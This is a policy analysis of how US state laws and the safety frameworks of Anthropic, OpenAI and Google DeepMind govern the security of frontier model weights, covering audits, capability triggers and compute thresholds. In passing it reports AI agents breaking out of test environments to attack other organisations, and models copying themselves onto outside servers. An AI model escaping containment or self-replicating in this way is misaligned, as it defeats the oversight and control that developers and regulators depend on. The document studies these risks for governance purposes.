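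The Illinois definition of a frontier developer differs slightly from the one in SB 53, and the difference matters during training. SB 53 covers a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and doesn't mention intention. A company in the middle of its first large run could therefore argue that it has not yet used 10^26 operations and has no obligations until it does. A court might reject this literal reading, as it probably would in California, but the argument is stronger in Illinois.

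The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. In the meantime, a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers matters such as the company's identity, addresses and owners, not security. The ban on materially false statements about a company's framework has no later start date, so a developer that publishes a framework for California and misdescribes its compliance could be in breach of Illinois law from 1 January 2027.

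Illinois also copied SB 53's weak rule on theft, under which unauthorised copying of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The penalty clause in the engrossed bill, a version that preceded final passage, expressly covers a developer that fails to follow its own framework or skips its audit. At recent chip rental prices, $3 million is about 1% to 3% of the cost of a training run at the compute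 threshold.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. Because that section contains the framework duty, the auditor must examine whether the company protects its weights as it promised. The law firm Akerman also describes the audits as a check on whether developers follow their stated protocols, and says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify this.

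The auditor checks whether the company has implemented the security measures in its framework, not whether those measures are good enough. If a framework committed the company only to SL1 measures and the company had implemented all of them, the auditor would have to report that it had complied on this point. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the act provides for recommendations about compliance with section 10, which sets no minimum level of security.

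How deeply the auditor looks will depend on how the company words its promises. The auditor can easily check a promise to encrypt all stored weights by looking at configuration files and a sample of servers. To check a promise to stop organised criminals from taking the weights, the auditor would have to judge how well the defences work, perhaps with a simulated attack. A company that wants an easy audit will therefore promise measures rather than results. A list of measures is at least more specific than "industry-leading security".

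The act gives the auditor some useful powers. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain any material departure from the requirements. But access to "materials" may not include permission to test the developer's systems by attacking them. The auditor must also have experience in the safety of frontier models but not in information security, so an excellent evaluator of dangerous capabilities could qualify and might know little about protecting a data centre.

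Auditors can also create a security risk, since a thief could bribe or impersonate any outsider with access to sensitive systems. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on company premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These precautions are sensible for documents that describe a company's defences, but an uncooperative developer could use them to make the audit slow and shallow.

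The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the act permits redactions even when the Attorney General asks for access. Illinois officials could therefore learn that a company had departed from its framework without learning which protection had failed.

The audit could still reveal some thefts. If a spy copied the weights because an employee had ignored the company's own access rules, the auditor should describe the violation as a material deviation, even if no one was injured. The auditor need not report a theft that succeeded despite full compliance.

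| Law | Who has a security duty | What the developer must do about security | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, with over $100 million spent on such models in total | Implement a protocol with reasonable protections before deployment | None required |
| RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Describe its security in a framework and follow it | None required |
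| Illinois SB 315, framework from January 2028 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with over $500 million in group revenue | Describe its security in a framework and follow it | Annual audit of compliance |

### California's new auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that could supply the auditors SB 53 lacks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

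The two laws concern the people who check AI companies. According to the Governor, neither sets a security level for model weights. Registered auditors assess compliance with state law, so one could examine whether a company follows the weight-security section of its SB 53 framework, but SB 53 still doesn't require an audit.

That same month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch" for dangerous models. Newsom also told the agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

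### The November recommendations

On 18 November, Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by the state's Government Operations Agency. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. Its main proposal would reverse the principle of SB 53 by having the state, rather than each company, set the baseline standards that developers must meet. Independent organisations would test whether developers met them.

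The report recommends state standards for safety, security and transparency that refer to national and international ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The announced recommendations leave the content of those standards for later, including how strong an attacker companies would have to stop from stealing their weights. "Security" could also mean preventing a model from hacking other people's computers, which was the more pressing concern after the summer's attacks, so legislators who want to protect weights would do well to say so in the statute.

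It is also unclear which companies the standards would cover. The Governor's office refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on a report by Anadolu Agency, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the standards applied to every AI company, training compute would no longer determine who had a security duty, and a start-up with a small customer-service model might have to meet a standard meant for the most capable models. UA.News' description would fit the existing thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A graduated standard could cover every company and require the expensive measures only for dangerous models, but it would still need a criterion for separating the grades.

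The proposals are clearer about timing, with independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. A security standard on that timetable would cover weights during training, whereas SB 53 leaves the courts to decide whether they are covered. SB 1047 would have required a company to have its defences ready before training began, but this standard might not. Stronger defences can take years to build, so a standard that applied from the first day would need a long notice period or a requirement to prepare in advance.

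The verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would improve on the Illinois audit because the auditor would measure a company against the state's standards rather than the company's own promises, and officials could read what the auditor found.

The state would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer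 still chooses which auditor to hire the next year.

Other recommendations would affect weight security indirectly. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors would help because those who test a company's defences may be the first to notice a broken promise. The shorter reporting period would do little for stolen weights unless the Legislature also dropped the condition that someone be injured. The report recommends expanding incident reporting, and that would be a good time to drop the condition.

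The most publicised proposal would let officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The company could challenge the order in court afterwards. A shutdown in California would stop only the copies the company controls, not those stolen by a foreign government or criminal group, or those the model had made of itself on an outside server. The shutdown power therefore makes weight security more important, because the state would rely on the company to know where every copy is.

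California would also gain the authority to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would do this by capping the computing power a company may devote to AI systems doing AI research. Unlike the thresholds in SB 53 and SB 315, this cap would be based on how a company uses its compute across many experiments, and it would not by itself identify which weights need guarding.

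None of these proposals is law. California's Legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How much should a state prescribe?

A week before Newsom's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment published advice on carrying out SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues would keep the "trust but verify" approach, but they call the act a first step and want California to build up its capacity for evaluation. They say that how much detail a framework must contain is one of the early choices that will shape the law's effect for years. This choice is decisive for the security of weights, because neither an auditor nor a court can hold a company to a commitment so vague that nothing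 would breach it.

The Carnegie group's membership shows how small this field is. One of the writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but they are relevant to advice on how strictly a state should supervise those companies.

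*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a state that wrote specific security measures into law in 2026 might be enforcing obsolete ones by 2029.

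Bailey's argument is weaker for weight security than for most AI safeguards. Methods of testing a model for dangerous abilities change quickly, but encryption, limits on access and separate networks are older than large AI models, and companies can use them regardless of what a model can do. A statute could also specify which attackers the security must stop, as RAND's levels do, and let the methods change. It would still be difficult to decide which models deserve protection against which attackers, and Bailey's caution has more force there.

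### Washington's order, accord and testing programme

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws without putting a security duty in their place. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticises the result for leaving safety decisions to the companies.

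A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states' duties stand until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them (preemption). Congress came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Wiblin reports that preemption is "basically off the table" for the session after the November 2026 elections and expects the next Congress to struggle to find the votes for it. He considers a court challenge the greater risk. However, he is campaigning for California's plan and relies partly on what he hears in Washington, so his assessment is an informed guess at best.

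Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as substantially equivalent. The conditions for approval cover incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, but include no specific requirement about weights. Illinois could therefore approve a federal standard that protects weights less well than SB 315 does. However, a developer would be deemed compliant only "to the extent" that it met the federal requirements, which gives the state some room to insist on the rest of its own.

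The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, would not qualify as a substitute. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it creates no court-enforceable duty to secure weights. A company's internal controls may well include security, but the company can weaken them without breaking any law.

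In practice the federal government has more influence than its voluntary programmes suggest. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues that the testing programme created that month had become a de facto licensing system. Officials had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and at their request OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to satisfy them. A government in this position could demand better protection of weights before agreeing to a release, but companies have no standard to build towards, and the demand would come after training had ended.

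*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that has not become a bill, sets out a more orderly federal approach. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. The levels would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. Such a scale could provide an official decision on which models need which protection, which RAND's scale lacks. The agencies would have only six months to publish it.

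### One national rule or several state rules

According to MultiState, OpenAI supports harmonised rules but has also come to endorse the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and would extend the requirement to companies that host models for others. This extension is useful because SB 53 and SB 315 impose their framework duties on the developer, whose weights may also be stored in another company's data centre.

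The case for a single national rule is stronger for weight security than for most AI policy. The attackers who matter most are foreign states, and federal agencies know far more about them than a state emergency office does. Those agencies can warn a company about a planned attack, vet its employees and share classified evidence about which defences have failed. A company also can't protect the same weights to one standard for Illinois and another for California, so the strictest state sets the standard for the whole country, even though people in other states can't vote there.

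But weights can't be guarded state by state, which also helps the case for state action. If California makes a company secure its weights properly, people in every other state benefit. It would be a serious problem if two states demanded incompatible measures, but the present laws are so similar that one framework should satisfy nearly all of their security requirements. The duplication is mostly paperwork and, from 2028, one extra audit.

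Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. A federal minimum would give developers a common standard and still let states respond to new dangers before Congress did. Companies would object, correctly, that it does not give them the single rule they want. A federal law that overrode state laws without setting a security standard would give them that single rule by removing the only American requirements for weight security that any government is preparing to enforce.

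## What triggers stronger weight security inside the developers

SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it let each large developer decide how strongly to guard its weights. Most developers had already decided in voluntary safety policies, the oldest of which dates from September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. Their common elements include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. They also include measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights.

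Some companies now have a document written for regulators in addition to their own safety framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says it uses this second framework to evaluate models against capability tiers, and that the framework also covers the protection of weights. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework for the law. Google does not appear to have written a separate document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI. The difference matters because SB 53 does not bind a company to promises it makes only in a voluntary policy.

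| Developer | What triggers stronger weight security | When the developer measures it | Level promised | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | For risk reports every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | ASL-3, its own standard, or better | Mainly non-state groups, but not sophisticated insiders |
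| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Before release, and sometimes during development | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Insiders; no outside attacker named |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Before a new model's first external release, and after substantial changes | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at SL2+, state agencies at SL4 |
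| Meta (2025 policy) | "High" or "critical" contribution to a catastrophic scenario | During development | Access for a small team only, with protection against theft | None named |
| xAI (2025 policy) | None, since one standard covers all critical model information | No test needed | No RAND level | Motivated non-state attackers |

Meta and xAI may have changed their policies since 2025. Meta promised to prevent theft of its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

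### Anthropic's first policies and effective compute

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights if a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in biology. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

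To decide when to test its models, Anthropic also used "effective compute", which combines the number of operations with improvements in training methods. According to a footnote in the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute increases ninefold. A law that counts operations would measure only the threefold increase.

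Anthropic tested its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or sooner if enough time had passed. The 2023 policy also called for a buffer, so a model would pass only if its effective compute could grow sixfold without the model reaching the threshold. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that passed one test should still have been below the threshold at the next.

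The policy's buffer also gave Anthropic time to build stronger defences. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the footnote's example, a sixfold increase takes just under ten months. Two years' notice would have required an 81-fold buffer. The ninefold rate is only an illustration, but even at half that speed the sixfold buffer would have given well under two years. The security measures at the top of RAND's scale take longer than that to build.

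In practice the buffer did not work. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with any confidence. It also admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and considered both lapses to be of minimal risk. That seems right for the three days, but without the buffer Anthropic did not know how much time it had.

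Version 2.0, published that month, replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but doubled the time limit from three to six months of accumulated improvements after training.

Anthropic also rewrote the ASL-3 security standard to specify what the defences should achieve instead of particular measures. A critic pointed out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the company had promised a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented once RAND's report on weight security came out, but never published it. That October, Anthropic did describe 17 groups of planned controls, though it called the descriptions non-binding. For example, employees would get only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval, and the security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

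### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model did not need the standard, but that the company began implementing it because future models were increasingly likely to need it. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that one of the new protections limited outbound traffic to hinder theft of the weights.

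This is the clearest case of a developer preparing security for a model before it had proof of danger. Waiting for proof might have taken Anthropic a long time. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

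Eight days before activating the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. Version 2.1 of the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all employees whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the public version's safeguards than by stealing the weights. It considered the added risk from employees small because few of them could steal the weights.

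But the number of possible thieves is a poor measure of that risk. One employee who copied and published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not undo the release. The argument is stronger for an insider who steals for a single government, since a government with its own weapons scientists has less use for a model that helps beginners.

### What version 3.0 did to the security commitments

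In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, saying that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that the American political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the highest security requirements alone. On the last point, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

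The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two now differ widely on weight security.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
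| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research projects on "unprecedented levels of security", central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it will keep or strengthen its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer makes stronger security a condition for continuing to train. Version 2.1 of its policy set thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, and Anthropic had committed since the first version not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it can continue training with security below SL4 even after a model crosses the second or third threshold in the table.

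Anthropic still has goals for stronger security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that by April the company had chosen two of the ambitious security projects and begun work on them. Anthropic published the roadmap as public goals against which it would grade itself, and stated that they were not hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, found nothing in the new table that seemed likely to constrain the company in an important way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gives more weight to the regular risk reports and to the rule that executives and the board must approve large advances.

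Anthropic defends the change partly by pointing to its competitors. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief will target the one with the worst security, and the others will have spent a great deal without making anyone much safer. This argument is fair when the models are equally capable, but it fails when one company is well ahead. Anthropic has a separate rule for that case. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. But competitors do not publish their training plans, so Anthropic may never have that evidence, and the rule would then never apply.

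In version 3.0, Anthropic also stopped using effective compute to schedule tests. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any newly released model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If it decides that a model used only internally could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis. In the July 2026 version, effective growth appears only in the definition of the automated-research threshold. If progress would normally be ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would make it about 81-fold. Even then, Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed only if AI's contribution plausibly explained much of the increase and further acceleration seemed likely.

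### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, already linked security to capability. The company promised to tailor its security to any model whose risk was "high" or "critical" before safeguards, to prevent anyone from taking the model out of the company. It also hoped to forecast risks early enough to prepare its security in advance.

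The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also reduce the risks at that stage, whether or not it plans a release. According to a critic's reading in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in any of the three categories (biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement) triggers security controls, while the safeguards against misuse apply only to external release in the first two. The critic also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical.

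OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code, is arranged differently. Its top risk tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the definition of Critical, but the section on security has a single list of protections for every tier:

- encryption of weights in storage and in transit
- approval by more than one person, with detailed logs of access
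- limits on the rate at which anyone can use an interface to the weights
- screening and monitoring of staff
- isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default

These measures are sensible and roughly comparable to SL2, with some parts of SL3. However, OpenAI does not promise in this document to add or strengthen any of them when a model moves up a tier. It also names no outside attacker. If OpenAI broke its voluntary promise to protect a Critical model more strongly, California would have trouble showing that this violated the published framework.

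### The pause in work on Astra

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, after several days of tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity by GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model met this definition.

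OpenAI announced the conclusion the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including stronger protection and encryption of weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

OpenAI acted before release and did not wait for proof that the model was over the threshold, which is how a capability trigger ought to work. But it acted on preliminary tests of an existing model rather than a forecast. It had trained Astra under its earlier security arrangements and strengthened them when the results came in. Pausing work reduces the number of people and programs that handle the weights, but a stored copy is no harder to steal until the new encryption and access controls are in place.

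On 18 August OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra's results and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This second pause comes closer to acting on a forecast, because the run's weights did not exist yet.

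### How Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five developers to match each capability threshold to a level on RAND's scale. It introduced these recommended levels in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) raised the level for misuse from SL2 to "SL2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state.

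| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google's reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Those attackers are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights |
| Gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Defenders can adapt, partly with automated tools |
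| Manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | The acceleration depends on other systems as well as the weights |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | None, but the whole field must adopt it |

Google's reasons make its policy easier to criticise than the others, which is a strength. In justifying the weapons threshold, Google assumes that whoever steals the weights also wants the weapon, but a skilled group could steal them and then sell or publish them. SL2+ partly covers this risk because it takes well-resourced criminals into account, but it is not presented as protection against a state.

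A model reaches the SL3 threshold only after Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially sped up as a result. By then the weights have existed for some time and are known to be valuable. Google may notice earlier, because it sets "alert thresholds" to detect when a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert leads to an analysis and a response plan, which may or may not include stronger security.

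Google does the full assessment before a new model's first external release. For later versions, it checks at the end of a round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning whether the model has changed enough to need another. Once a model has reached a critical level, Google requires adequate security before any further development, not only before release. It does not require a test partway through the main training run.

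Google can also proceed below the recommended level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for example because its existing measures match those protecting other models of similar capability. If no competitor has reached SL3, Google could decide that it need not either. The company says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommendations, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies security measures before models reach the thresholds. It also says it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches a level. Waiting until then may do no harm for encryption or staff vetting, but it would be too late for an SL4 data centre.

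### Whether any developer uses raw compute

None of the five companies has set a number of operations at which it strengthens weight security. Anthropic came closest. Between 2023 and early 2026, it used effective compute to decide when to test a model, then set the level of security based on the test results. Google considers a model's size, origin and general benchmark scores when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment, which is also a decision about testing rather than security.

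OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to raw compute because it covers the models that SB 53 and the EU AI Act define by compute thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal thresholds. The developers have therefore ended up close to what Heim and Koessler proposed for most safeguards. The disagreement is over whether weight security should be an exception.

### What outsiders have checked

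There is very little independent evidence about whether companies keep their promises to meet ASL-3 or SL2+. No outsider appears to have published an assessment of how hard it would be to steal the weights of any of these five companies. The existing reviews mostly compare documents. METR compared the contents of twelve policies, and the GovAI member reviewed Google's framework, but neither tested any defences. The GovAI member welcomed SL2+ as a stronger standard but found that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

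The companies do hire people to test their security. OpenAI reports penetration tests, certification to the information-security standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Google also tests its infrastructure by attacking it. These checks are worthwhile, and a bank or cloud company would undergo much the same ones. Passing them shows that a company runs a competent security programme, but not that it could keep a criminal syndicate, let alone an intelligence service, from getting the weights.

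Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders examine its reasoning, but not very far on security. Roughly once a year it commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, which it says will not cover substantive outcomes. It must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Reviewers need expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic does not require them to know anything about protecting data. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have the same weakness.

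Publishing the details of a security test would help thieves, but an assessor could report which classes of attacker got through, and which did not, without describing how. Until someone does this, a developer's stated security level reflects what it intends to do and how it rates its own defences.

### Does a capability trigger come too late?

Developers argue for capability triggers on the grounds that strong security is expensive and should be reserved for dangerous models. Isolated networks and approval procedures slow down researchers, who need to run experiments on the weights every day. Google refers repeatedly to these "costs to innovation" when it explains why it stops at SL2+. A company that guarded every large model this heavily would waste much of the effort on models that could do no serious harm, or that were no better than ones anyone can download. Capability triggers also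 cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous, provided the developer tests it.

Critics agree that capability is the right concern, but object that developers can test for it only once the weights exist, which is too late to start building the strongest defences. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that if powerful AI arrives soon, the most useful thing a developer can do is have extreme security in place by the time AI substantially accelerates research. The commenter doubts that even SL4 would be enough, because such a model would be among the most sought-after objects in the world. Google recommends SL3 for roughly that stage.

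One reply is that developers know how past models improved with compute, so they can forecast when the next will cross a threshold. The record so far is discouraging. Anthropic tried to turn forecasting into a rule but gave up the sixfold buffer within about a year. OpenAI set out in 2023 to gain lead time, but in 2026 it was still adding controls after Astra's test results. Forecasts may still be good enough for security, which needs only a rough date. A company that expects to cross a threshold in one to three years should start building its defenses now, and an error of six months would not change that.

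Developers could also test early copies of a model during training. This costs little compared with the run and would shorten the time a dangerous model has only ordinary protection. But early copies have not had the later training that brings out many of a model's abilities, so the tests may underestimate what a thief could get out of the weights. A warning halfway through a three-month run leaves only six weeks, which is enough time for a company to turn on controls it has already built but not to construct a new facility.

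A third answer is to keep one standing level of security for all large models. xAI's 2025 policy took this approach, and OpenAI's list of protections under SB 53 does something similar. Anthropic's ASL-3 has become a standing level in practice, and Mowshowitz says the company should continue to apply it to all its models. Such a level protects a model from the first day of training without anyone having to predict or measure anything.

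The difficulty is deciding how much security to require. Anthropic reported that it could implement ASL-3 with a reasonable burden on its operations, so something like SL3 seems feasible for every leading developer. Anthropic and Google both say that higher levels require the whole industry to act together. They have an interest in saying so, but they are probably right that a company that moved to SL4 alone would slow its own research. This is an argument for a legal requirement, which would impose the burden on all of them at once.

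A standing level also needs a rule that determines, before training starts, which models are large enough to count. A compute threshold can do this but capability tests cannot, so the critics' position leads back to combining the two. Crossing the compute threshold would bring a fixed minimum into force at the start of a run, and test results or forecasts would raise it. Developers would still need a date by which they must begin work on the next level, and none of the three companies with current policies has set one for SL4.

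## Does training compute still identify the models that need protection?

A compute threshold can require developers to have security in place before a training run begins, but this is useful only if the threshold covers the right models. The models that need weight security are closed models that could help a thief do serious harm and have no freely downloadable equivalent. Researchers disagreed in 2024 about how well training compute identifies dangerous models, and developers have since changed how they train models.

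### The debate in 2024

Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws, the finding from past training runs that a model's errors in predicting text fall by a fairly predictable amount as developers use more compute. They accept that capability tests and effective compute track risk more closely, but both are much harder to use early and cheaply. The EU already uses a similarly crude first filter for online platforms. Platforms must assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users, although a platform that large may do little harm.

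*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed threshold. Better data and training methods improve a model with little extra compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

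Comparing models by parameter count overstates Hooker's point, because the laws count operations. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, so the usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama, the better model, still took only about a fifth of the compute. But both runs were well below 10^25 FLOP, and Llama was newer, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model can beat the best large models of its own year.

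Hooker also argues that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is highly uncertain. They can accept this because they would use the threshold mainly to select models for closer scrutiny. A law that required SL3 defences from 10^25 FLOP would need a stronger justification for that number than they do.

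The leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute, but this stopped being true in 2025. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* cited the earlier pattern to defend thresholds against critics.

### Better models from smaller runs

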